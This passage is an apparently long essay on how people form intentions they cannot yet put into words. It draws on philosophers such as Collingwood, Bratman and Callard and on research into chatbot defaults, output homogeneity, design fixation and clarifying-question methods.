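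Collingwood also distinguishes expressing an emotion from describing it. Saying "I am angry" puts the feeling in a class with all other anger, whereas expressing it brings out what is peculiar to this anger, with this person, over this matter. If a friend asks the woman what she wants to say and she answers "something affectionate", her answer fits thousands of toasts. On his account, she will find out which affection she means only when she has the words for it, and those words may not include "affection".

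Collingwood argues that when someone reads a poem and understands it, they express their own emotions in the poet's words, which makes those words theirs. He quotes Alexander Pope's line about saying what everyone has felt but nobody has put so well. The woman could therefore find in a friend's draft what she had been unable to say. But she must be capable of the feeling herself, because a draft can't express a tenderness she doesn't have.

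Collingwood takes Meno's last question seriously. He says any theory of art has to explain how an artist can reject one version of a line after another and then accept one. He thinks the artist knows what he is trying to do, even if he can't describe it, and remembers what succeeding felt like before. But the artist's sense of having succeeded can be mistaken. Someone who shrinks from an emotion may disguise it as a different one or pretend that it belongs to somebody else. This evasion spoils the work and also keeps him from seeing that the work is spoiled. Collingwood calls this a corruption of consciousness and thinks every artist struggles with it. For example, if the woman resents her sister but would rather not know it, she might write something sugary, feel relieved to be done, and mistake that for the relief of having got it right.

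The main difficulty for the theory is whether the artist finds the emotion or makes it. Collingwood writes that the emotion must exist before the artist starts to express it, and that on a given occasion only one work will express it. The poet would then have a standard from the start, hidden in his own feeling. But Collingwood also writes that an artist's "knowing of himself is a making of himself", because becoming conscious of a raw feeling changes it. University lecture notes titled *R. G. Collingwood* illustrate the problem with clay, which is a shapeless lump until somebody gives it a shape by extruding it. Dilworth (2004), in *Artistic Expression as Interpretation*, argues that Collingwood's view can't account for genuinely creative work, and would replace expression with interpretation.

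Her feelings about her sister probably allow more than one honest toast. She could probably write a plain one and a teasing one and mean every word of both. Collingwood could answer that the two toasts express different emotions, and that whichever one she completes shows which emotion she had. But if the finished toast is our only evidence of the emotion, we have no way to check that it expresses that emotion correctly.

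Another objection is that Collingwood separates art from craft too sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* notes that, on his view, an artist working purely as an artist could never set out to write a tragedy, since that would mean knowing in advance what kind of emotion the work would express. The woman already knows the wedding toast's occasion and word limit, and she knows that she hopes to move the guests, which Collingwood classes as craft when done deliberately. So his theory applies only to what she does not yet know about the toast.

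### Making a vague end specific

Unlike Collingwood, who relied on feeling, another group of philosophers relied on reasoning. They argued against a tradition that Garver, in a review of Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* (1994), sums up in maxims such as Aristotle's "we deliberate only about means" and David Hume's "reason is the slave of the passions". If both maxims are right, the woman can use reason to work out how to write a teasing toast, but not to decide whether to tease.

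Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people deliberate about ends, and that finding the means to one settled end is a technical problem. Whatever a person does will serve some of their ends and set back others, so they have to consider how much each one matters. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), added that many ends are too vague to have means. Someone who wants an interesting holiday usually has enough information about trains, but they can't choose a ticket until they work out what would count as an interesting holiday for them. In such cases, Wiggins argued, deliberation is a search for the best specification of the end.

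Richardson turned this into a definition, and the main part of it is easy to state with sets. Let E be everything that would fulfil the vague end, and E′ everything that would fulfil the more specific one. Then the new end must satisfy

E′ ⊆ E

so that whatever fulfils the new end also fulfils the old one. The new end must also add something relevant to the old, such as how, when or for whom one is to pursue it. Suppose the woman starts with "a toast that does right by my sister". Adding "and has *and* as its fourth word" meets the first condition but fails the second. Adding "by thanking her for the winter we nursed our father" meets both. She couldn't have deduced that from the vague end, which doesn't mention the winter. Nor is it a means in the ordinary sense, because giving thanks doesn't cause her to do right by her sister at some later point. It is one way of doing right by her.

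But teasing her sister and plain affection also pass both tests. Richardson therefore asks in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, how one can avoid choosing among specifications arbitrarily. Drawing on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, he answers that one should pick the specification that fits best with all one's other ends, and that a trained perception of the situation helps bring the relevant ends to mind.

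For example, the woman may want to avoid making her mother cry in front of the guests, may want to end the coolness between herself and her sister, and may hate pretending. A toast about her father's illness would be honest and might end the coolness, but it would upset her mother. A plain toast would spare her mother but feel like pretending. Once she has all these aims in mind, she may think of a light toast with a single sentence about that winter. None of the three completions described earlier was quite like that, so considering fit can help her produce a new option as well as rank the old ones.

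The chief objection is that fit doesn't always single out one option, because she can adjust her other ends too. If she decides that their mother is tougher than she looks, the toast about the illness fits. Both sets of ends are coherent. A coherent set of ends can also be a poor one, as when a vain man arranges his life around being admired. Richardson's appeal to trained perception is presumably meant to rule out such cases, since a perceptive person sees what matters in a situation. But a sceptic about ends will deny that there is anything to see, and Richardson can't use perception to prove the sceptic wrong without assuming that it is accurate.

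### Plans with gaps

Ram and colleagues borrowed Michael Bratman's idea that people can commit to a goal before settling its details. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains that this is sensible because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Planning everything in advance would waste effort on circumstances that never arise, but without any plans people couldn't promise to be anywhere at a given time. So they form partial plans, settling some matters early and leaving the rest until they know more or have to decide.

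Suppose the woman agrees in March to give a toast in June. She doesn't yet know what she will say, but her plan already rules out some options, such as a flight that leaves during the reception, and requires her to work out the words. Bratman holds that intentions are subject to demands that don't apply to desires. Her plans must be consistent with one another and with what she believes. She can want both to give the toast and to avoid giving it, but she can't reasonably intend both. She must also fill in her plans by the time she needs to act, and she shouldn't reconsider them without a reason.

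This is a practical answer to the first half of Meno's challenge. She can commit to "whatever I end up saying to my sister" and organize a search around it, just as someone can set aside an evening for a friend before either has thought about what to do.

These demands are formal, however. She must fill the gap by June with something that does not clash with her other plans, and a teasing toast and a plain one meet those requirements equally well. She also cannot make one of them the better choice just by deciding on it. Bratman warned against this kind of bootstrapping, because if forming an intention automatically created a reason to carry it out, a person could make a foolish action reasonable by resolving to do it.

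In later essays, Bratman suggested that when someone's judgments of value leave a question open, they may settle it by adopting a policy about which considerations to give weight to. The woman could decide to give humour a lot of weight in how she deals with her family. This would make her later choices more consistent, and the policy would be her own in a fairly strong sense. It would give her a way to go on, but it wouldn't show that a more solemn policy would have been a mistake.

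### Acting for a value one does not yet grasp

Bratman's planner already cares about the end and lacks only the details. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices in which the caring itself may change. Her main example is whether to have a first child. Standard decision theory would have a person calculate the expected utility of each act *a*:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

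Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if she does *a*, and u(o) is how much she values that outcome. Other parents can help her estimate the probabilities. But Paul argues that she can't assign a value to being a parent, because she can't know what it will be like for her until she is one. Becoming a parent may also change what she values.

The second problem arises even if she knows all the numbers. Suppose she rates a life without children at 6 and life as a parent at 4, but knows that as a parent she would rate them at 3 and 9. She should decline if she goes by her present values but go ahead if she goes by her future ones, and the formula has no rule for choosing between them. Paul proposes that she can choose according to whether she wants to discover what life as a parent would be like and who she would become.

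In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people acquire new desires gradually, not through a single decision. Thomason's review of the book gives the example of becoming a parent. People imagine it, read about it and spend time with other people's children, with false starts along the way, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is one point in a longer process. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review, earlier accounts of transformative choice had allowed that people can decide to acquire desires they don't yet endorse, but still assumed that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change proceeds by itself.

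Hartman (2019), in another review of *Aspiration*, gives the example of Gina, a student who wonders whether to take a music appreciation course. She doesn't much value classical music, but she has glimpsed enough of its value to be dissatisfied with her indifference. She can't say what she hopes to gain, because if she fully understood it, she would already value it.

Callard explains what Gina does with what she calls a proleptic reason, which combines things that appeal to Gina now, such as the grade, with the outlook of the person she is trying to become. Gina acts on what appeals to her now while recognizing that it is a stand-in for something better. Callard thinks the usual kinds of reason don't explain this. Gina's reason can't be the full value of the music, because she doesn't yet grasp it. It also can't be just the grade or the pleasure of seeming cultivated, because then she would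 have no cause to regard her boredom in the concert hall as her own failing.

The mourner could be in a similar position. He may begin his essay because the family expects one, while sensing that this is a weak reason and that he could do justice to his grandmother in some way he doesn't yet understand. Callard's account explains why he is dissatisfied with drafts that would please the family. If we treated the family's approval as his whole aim, his dissatisfaction would look like confusion.

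Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that Callard has noticed something real but finds her theory of it "more baffling than enlightening". He objects that her aspirants don't desire what they pursue and have only an intellectual respect for it. One can take this objection further. If Gina has enjoyed two minutes of a Schubert quintet, she has an ordinary reason to listen to the rest, and as she hears more she will enjoy more and have better reasons. A series of ordinary reasons, each resting on a partial grasp of the value, might then be enough to explain how she comes to value the music, with no need for a new category of reason.

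DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes a passage in which Callard says that at some point it becomes appropriate for others to tell an aspirant to try harder or give up. Those others need relevant expertise and must know the person well. Gina's teacher qualifies because the teacher already loves the music that Gina is learning to love. The mourner, whose intent for his essay is still unformed, has no such person. His cousins know him and an editor knows about essays, but no one has already arrived at the view of his grandmother that he is working towards.

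### What makes one completion better than another?

All four accounts face a version of the same dilemma. If a person's new end follows from what they already cared about, they had it implicitly all along and only found it. If it doesn't follow, it seems arbitrary that they adopted this end and not another. Callard discusses the dilemma as a problem about how anyone could create a new self, but it applies equally to how the woman could create a standard for a toast, where less is at stake. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the evidence that people construct many of their preferences on the spot suggests that they often adopt ends that nothing in them had determined.

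Fit with her other goals is the most useful of the proposed answers, because she can examine it before she commits and explain it to someone else. It rules out the toast that would lead to a quarrel with their mother. But it is only as good as those goals, and it sometimes fails to decide between two candidates.

Collingwood's sense of having got it right may then help her decide between them. It can pick up things she would never put on a list, such as a false note in the last line. But she may also feel relief for other reasons, such as being finished. Rereading the toast in the morning is a partial check, because a feeling that came mostly from tiredness will probably have gone by then.

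Callard gives more authority to the person one becomes, and in her view the later outlook explains why the earlier efforts were worthwhile. But a person's later endorsement of a completion doesn't show that it was right. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) shows why with the example of a teenager who has a baby now. She will love that child and later be reasonably glad she didn't wait. It doesn't follow that she ought to have a baby now, because if she waited, she would be just as glad about a different child. In the same way, the woman may come to endorse whichever toast she gives, because her sister hugs her and the evening becomes a happy memory.

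If she still endorses her toast a year later, that is weak evidence that it suited her, whereas regret would be much stronger evidence that it didn't. Suppose that some toasts really suit her better than others, and that she would later endorse 95% of the suitable ones and 80% of the unsuitable ones, and regret the rest (both figures are invented). Endorsement then raises the odds that the toast was suitable by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while regret raises the odds that it was unsuitable by a factor of 0.20/0.05, or 4.

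The sceptical answer is that nothing makes one completion better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* treats whether the norms of practical reasoning provide any means of criticizing ends as a large open question. Jean-Paul Sartre defended a version of the sceptical view in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) by comparing moral choice to painting. Nobody asks which picture a painter ought to paint, he said, because no picture is defined in advance, and the one he ought to have painted is the one he will have painted. But Sartre also allowed that people can judge the finished picture by how well it holds together and how it relates to what the painter was trying to do, so even on his view a picture can fail.

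The few requirements the woman started with already rule out some ways of completing her intent, so the strong sceptical claim that any completion would be as good as any other is false. A weaker sceptical claim is that nothing fixed beforehand makes one of the remaining completions correct. This seems right in at least some cases, and none of the four accounts refutes it. Collingwood's comes closest, but only where the emotion was already definite before she found the words.

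If the weaker claim is true, her search can still succeed, although Meno's third question no longer has the answer he was asking for. She won't know the right toast as "the thing she did not know", because there was no such thing. But her choice can still be criticized, unlike a coin toss between toasts she didn't care about. A friend who says she chose the wrong toast will have to name something she cares about that the toast leaves out, and she may realize on reflection that the friend is right.

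## What happens when the task is run before the intent exists

The mourner asked for a roughly 800-word essay about his grandmother's shop before he knew whether its story was funny or sad. A typical chatbot will write the essay anyway. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models only the first piece of a request for a database query or a call to another program, and the models usually attempted a complete answer at once.

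The model has to choose a tone when it writes the opening sentence. If it starts with the bell over the shop door, a tender second sentence becomes much more likely than a farcical one, and the rest of the essay keeps that tone. A flood in the stockroom becomes a story about helpful neighbours, and the last paragraph explains what he learned from the shop. The mourner chose the subject and the length. Everything else came from the model's most likely choices, and he can't tell from the text on the screen which decisions were his. Ram and colleagues observe that a system can shape intent without taking the initiative, "as when it silently fills in a default".

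Now that he has a finished essay in front of him, he has stopped wondering what to say about his grandmother and started wondering what to change in the draft. He types "a bit less sentimental". The model's input includes the draft as well as his comment, so it returns much the same essay with fewer adjectives. After four rounds he has approved every change, but neither he nor the model has tried a comic version.

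This story is invented. The relevant studies tested its steps separately. They did not first check whether their users had a standard, so most of those users may have known what they wanted.

### How similar the defaults are

If defaults varied widely, an uneasy user could run the request again, or try another chatbot, and see a quite different essay. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from logs of real conversations and chose 100 of them. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and calculated how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

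When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models asked for a motto for a self-help page both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

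A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only to give a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the same data, using pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same register. That doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

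Counting ideas is more informative for a single user. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from fifteen newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and less common comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and glaciers. A river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had gathered. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Across all twelve, the most common idea for each topic accounted for an average of 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

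These shares give a rough idea of how well it works to ask again. If someone draws three time metaphors at random from the pool of 750, the chance that all three contain a river is

0.805³ ≈ 0.52

If 48% of responses on a topic use the most common idea, the chance that all three responses use it is only about 11%. Three chatbots would therefore usually show the user at least two ideas, which is more variety than the word "hivemind" suggests. Three runs of a single model would probably show fewer.

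Neither study compared the models with people. The river is an old metaphor for time, and human writers might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Even if a comparison showed that 80% of people would choose a river after thinking about it, the default would still give the other 20% little help in finding out that they want something else.

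The less common ideas do come up when someone asks for them. In one test, Schaeffer and colleagues told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. The leading idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and the study did not check whether the metaphors were any good. Still, the mourner could make a request like this without having formed a view of his grandmother, because he would only need to suspect that the first essay was a default.

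Automatic quality checks may make the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each response in a large set. Models that rate other models' output matched these human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even when overall quality was comparable. A company that uses such a model to pick the best of several essays could discard the one that would have suited the mourner.

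### What people keep from a first version

Designers call getting stuck on an early idea "design fixation", and research on it predates generative AI. In Jansson and Smith's experiments, people who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as people who didn't, but their designs resembled the example more closely.

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, adapted this method to the image generator Midjourney. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring chatbot. The brief included an example avatar with 14 features that the researchers could count. Twenty worked unaided, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could use Midjourney.

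Their statistical estimates, converted into counts, imply that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when people worked unaided, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. The Midjourney group's ideas were also slightly less original, and there is weak evidence that the group produced fewer and less varied sketches.

The small gap between Midjourney and image search suggests that finished pictures in general encourage copying, whether or not a model made them. The experiment measured copying from the example in the brief, not from Midjourney's first image. Someone who abandoned the example and copied Midjourney instead would get a low fixation score, so the score could miss the behaviour that matters for the mourner. From the prompts, sketches and interviews, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues concluded that some people's fixation had moved from the example to the generated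 pictures, which they call "fixation displacement".

Later work has not settled how strong the effect is. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, describes the experimental results on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. More recently, researchers have studied what people do with a model's suggestions. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to redesign the Google or Apple health app with Figma Make, which turns a written description into a working interface. Participants often kept or adapted features the tool had introduced. Their charts varied a good deal between participants, but their designs for talking to an AI were mostly the familiar chat window.

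With no comparison group, the study can't show that people would have designed something different without the tool. Keeping a feature it added isn't necessarily a mistake. The tool also made concrete some ideas that participants could describe only loosely, and they felt more in control when its additions fitted their intentions. The mourner might likewise see the bell over the door and realize that it belongs in the essay. But he might also keep it just because it is already there, and the finished essay would look the same either way.

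In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, participants often disliked the first draft, but most kept revising it instead of starting again. A few abandoned the AI's text early or limited its role. Rewarding people for originality changed how they described their own part in the work, so whether people build on the first draft probably depends partly on what they think the task requires.

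### Revising without getting anywhere

Small revisions suit the editor because she has a settled, if unstated, standard, and each judgment she makes brings the essay closer to something she would publish. The mourner makes progress by ruling out some of the intentions he could still form. If he asks for fewer adjectives, the revised essay may read better without bringing him any closer to knowing whether the story is funny.

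Small revisions explore few of the possible essays. Suppose his essay depends on five decisions with two options each: funny or sad, his voice or his grandmother's, the shop's opening or its closing day, with or without the family quarrel, and ending in the past or the present. There are then 32 kinds of essay. If each comment changes at most one decision, he will see at most four of them after three rounds of revision, including the first draft, and all four will be fairly close to the default. A comment such as "it still isn't quite right" may change none of the decisions, because it doesn't specify which one to revisit.

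The model's handling of its own earlier text can add to the difficulty. Laban and colleagues split each of 600 complete instructions for programming, arithmetic, summarizing and similar tasks into pieces. One problem about making snowballs became five short messages giving the hourly rate, the target, the rate of melting and so on. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the fifteen models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When they received all the pieces in a single list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

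In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the final fifth. The comparison was not controlled, because models may guess early on some problems more than on others. But the answers also got longer as the conversations went on, and the last attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Laban and colleagues think the models kept building on assumptions from earlier attempts after the user had supplied the correct details.

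Newer models do better, but their scores still drop. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models. When the instruction was spread over several turns, GPT-4o scored 0.193 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4.5 scored 0.164 lower and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.137 lower. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

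On the tasks scored as pass or fail, removing the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 out of 1,924 conversations, or about 6%. Some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation between runs. Removing the replies helped a lot when the task was to call other programs but hurt when it was to write code, so an old draft can make later answers worse but can also contain useful work.

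These experiments don't test unformed intent, because the simulated user has the complete instruction from the start and reveals it gradually, with the last message always supplying whatever is still missing. Laban and colleagues also tested only tasks with answers they could score, and left open whether performance drops in the same way on creative writing. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users intend and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. That explanation also applies only when the user already intends something.

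Part of the finding probably applies to the mourner anyway, since a model can rely on an old draft whether or not the user's intent has formed. If he decides in the fifth round that the essay should be funny, almost every paragraph has to change. Laban and colleagues suspect that models get lost most easily on tasks like this, where one new detail alters the whole answer. The two models they tested on translation, which a model can do a few sentences at a time, showed no such drop.

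They advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and to take the result to a new conversation. This works for the accountant, because everything he said describes what he wanted from the beginning. It works less well for the mourner, whose messages include "less sentimental" and "keep the bell", which were reactions to a draft he never chose. If a new conversation starts with those reactions as requirements, it will reproduce much of the old essay. If he wants to know what else the notes could become, he should take only the notes and his original sentence.

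### When the default is good enough

People often accept other people's defaults, usually without harm. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, points out that programmers rarely read the thousands of lines of code in a library they install, relying instead on a short description and many unwritten assumptions. Yang and colleagues also found that models correctly guessed many of the requirements left out of their prompts.

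Forming a view takes effort, and for many requests the result isn't worth it. Someone who needs an automatic reply for a week's holiday may never have thought about its tone, and might turn out to have opinions if pressed. Let *q* be the chance that she would end up wanting something the default doesn't provide, *L* the loss if she uses the default in that case, and *c* the cost of working out what she wants. If working it out would prevent the loss, accepting the default is the better choice when

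q × L < c

The loss can be measured in minutes of effort she would gladly spend to avoid it. For the holiday reply, suppose *q* is 0.5, *L* is 2 minutes and *c* is 10 minutes. The expected loss is 1 minute, so she should send the default and go on holiday. For the toast at her sister's wedding, suppose *q* is 0.6, *L* is 300 minutes and *c* is 60. The expected loss is then 180 minutes, and an hour's thought is a bargain. (All these figures are invented.)

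She can usually tell which of *L* and *c* is larger, because she knows whether she can correct a poor result later and who will see it. The chance *q* is harder to judge, especially after reading a fluent draft. If she has seen only one version, she may conclude that she wanted nothing different when she just hasn't thought of an alternative. So it is better to decide how much the task matters before looking at the output.

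Users can also lose more by accepting a default when many others accept the same one. A river metaphor does no harm in one school essay, but if forty applicants to the same college all accept it, each loses some of the distinctiveness the essay was supposed to show, even though each made a sensible decision about their own time.

A quick draft can be the easiest way to start forming a view, provided the user treats it as one candidate among several. Some designers therefore want assistants to produce less polished work. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes rough drafts with comments that mark where the model was uncertain and suggest alternatives, partly to keep users from fixating on the first output. For the mourner, a comment beside the opening line saying that the flood could also be told as a funny story might be more useful than further polishing.

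## Asking the user, and where questions stop working

Before it writes anything, an assistant could ask the mourner what he wants. Reference librarians have long done this for a living. In the 1960s the library director Robert Taylor taped interviews with specialist librarians to find out how they went about it. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, distinguished four levels of a need for information:

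- The visceral need is a lack that the person feels, perhaps only as a vague dissatisfaction, and probably can't put into words.
- The conscious need is an ambiguous, rambling description in the person's own head.
- The formalized need is a clear statement of the question.
- The compromised need is the question the person finally puts to the library, recast to suit what they think its files can deliver.

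People who don't know the librarian well tend to open with a compromised need. One person asked for an address from a directory, and the request developed into a search for information on moulds. A skilled librarian works back from the request to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, and then translates that into a search. "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" also expresses a compromised need, because the woman has turned something unresolved between her and her sister into a task that chatbots do.

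The librarians collected information about the subject, the person's purpose and background, how the question fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. One librarian told him, "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants." Another said that having people write the question down didn't help at all, since writing gives no feedback. A person writing a prompt for a language model also gets no feedback until they send it.

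Taylor relied on expert testimony and acknowledged that nobody had figures on the process. He also chose librarians whose clients were motivated, critical and had some idea of what they would accept, so many of those clients already had at least part of a standard. A librarian can also change a client's need as well as uncover it. One of them explained, "We redefine the problem to match the search strategy."

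### Why people can't specify what they don't know

The information scientist Nicholas Belkin argued in 1980 that people look for information because they notice something missing or incoherent in what they know, which he called an anomalous state of knowledge. They generally can't specify what would fix it, because that is what they don't know.

*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) used this idea to criticize search systems that return whichever document best matches the query. These systems treat the query as a description of the ideal document. But people search for what they don't know, so there is little reason to expect their queries to resemble documents written by people who do. The paper proposed asking people about their problem instead of what they wanted to find.

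To try this out, Belkin and colleagues interviewed 27 people, most of whom had come to a University of London service for a literature search. They asked each person one open question about their research, the problem behind the search and the information they hoped to get. A program then drew a map of each answer by linking words that occurred close together. Most of the 17 people who returned a questionnaire found their map an adequate picture of their need, though many thought some links were too weak. Of 35 people whose statements the researchers analysed, only two seemed to have needs that suited ordinary matching. The researchers judged this by intuition, and they hadn't yet built a system to test whether the maps would find better documents.

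Both accounts only partly fit the mourner. An engineer whose stock is going mouldy may be unable to say what he needs to read, but he can test an answer by whether the mould stops. Belkin and colleagues likewise judge whether someone has filled the gap by looking at the problem that led them to search. The mourner is still working out what the essay should do, so he can't yet use that as a test. Still, the advice to begin with the purpose works well here too.

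### Choosing the most informative question

An assistant that can ask only one or two questions has to choose them carefully. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the standard rule to Dennis Lindley, who proposed it for scientific experiments in 1956. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies it to questions that a language model asks its user. The assistant lists the possible intents, gives each a probability, and works out how a user with each intent would answer. It then asks the question with the greatest expected information gain:

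gain(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | a)]

Here θ is the user's intent, a is the answer to question q, and H is entropy, the measure of spread that Hou and colleagues used. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty before asking. The second is its average uncertainty afterwards, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose the essay about the shop could be farcical, wry, mournful or angry, and the assistant considers the four equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it asks "Should the essay be light or dark?", either answer leaves two tones and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question provides 1 bit of information. "Should it be a farce?" provides less, about 0.81 bits on average. A yes settles the tone, but three times out of four the answer is no and three tones remain, so the average uncertainty left is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits.

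| Question | Gain from the accountant, who knows the answer | Gain from the mourner, who says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Should it be a farce? | 0.81 bits on average | 0 |
| Should it be light or dark? | 1 bit | 0 |
| What tone do you want? | 2 bits | 0 |

The mourner would say "I don't know" whichever of the four tones he eventually chose, so his answer doesn't change their probabilities. The rule still recommends asking him about tone, because the assistant calculates the gain from a question before asking it and assumes that every user can answer. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* acknowledges a version of this problem: the true gain depends on how the user would answer, which the assistant doesn't know.

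An assistant can do better by also considering that the user may not have settled on a tone. "I don't know" then becomes useful evidence that asking about tone again in different words wouldn't help. It still doesn't distinguish the mourner from the editor, who has a standard but can't describe it.

### What happens when the user has to answer

A question can produce misleading answers when users have no preference. Suppose an app asks 200 people what tone an essay should have and offers only two buttons, "light" and "dark". Half the people have a settled preference, split evenly between the two. The other half have none and press a button at random. About 100 people press "light", but only 50 of them prefer it.

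The app cannot tell these two groups of 50 apart because it has no way to record the difference, so it records a gain of 1 bit from every user. If it next asks those who chose "light" whether they want farce or wry humour, and the others whether they want a mournful or angry tone, it will have what looks like a complete intent for all 200. Pollsters come to record opinions that people don't hold in the same way, but the app also writes an essay from the answer. The mourner may then read a farce about his grandmother and assume it is what he asked for.

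A third button marked "I'm not sure yet" prevents much of this. Some people with a clear preference will press it to save effort, so the assistant loses some information. But a missing answer usually does less harm than an invented one, because the assistant can ask again later or try something else, whereas it has no reason to revisit a question that seems answered.

### GATE: questions tested on people

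*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) started much of the current work on language models that interview their users. It called its approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and tested it on three subjects: which online articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

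In the GATE conditions, GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes. Depending on the condition, it made up examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Other people wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences, and for articles there were also groups who only labelled existing examples. All 388 participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from what they had told it.

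GPT-4 predicted better from users' answers to its questions than from the paragraphs they wrote in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, although the study had too few people to establish this for the bread. People also generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph.

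The theory behind GATE represents each person by a fixed function *f* that gives their answer to every possible case. A good method predicts *f* closely with little effort. On this view, the person has a complete intent from the start, even if they struggle to describe it. But real participants may not have one, and the email results suggest that some didn't. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Perhaps this person had forgotten about universities, or perhaps they had no view on .edu addresses until they saw one. GATE's score counts the later judgment as correct in both cases.

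### Later systems: practice on users who know the answer

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly trained question-asking models on user simulators. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), a Questioner asked about a task, and a Roleplayer answered as an invented person whose preferences the Questioner couldn't see. An Oracle that could see those preferences wrote the response that would suit this person. The Questioner then trained on the questions that made the Oracle's response more probable. After two rounds, its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The invented person's intent is hidden but complete, since the Oracle can write the right response before the conversation begins.

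Developers usually reward a model for its next reply, and a finished draft tends to score better than a question, even if the draft later proves useless. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a training method that simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewards the reply for how the whole conversation turns out. A question that delays the draft by one turn can then score higher than an immediate draft.

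In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Some of them may well have been unsure what they wanted, but these measures don't show whether the model's questions helped them work it out. CollabLLM wasn't trained for such people, because its simulated users, according to *DiscoverLLM*, have hidden but fully formed goals. This hurt its performance when *DiscoverLLM* tested it on simulated users who couldn't yet answer its questions.

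Work from 2025 and 2026 chooses questions more systematically but mostly assumes the same kind of user as earlier work. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with complete profiles of people's taste in films, which a language model had compiled from their past ratings. They removed one piece at a time, beginning with the most specific, and had a model write a question to recover each piece. Then they trained another model to ask these questions in reverse order, so that it asks about genre before directors. They report that this model became much better at reconstructing the profiles.

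Montazeralghaem and colleagues' simulated user says "I don't know" when the profile contains no answer, and they take this to mean that the person has no specific preference. For films that is often reasonable. But the same rule would class the mourner as indifferent to tone, so the assistant could use its default.

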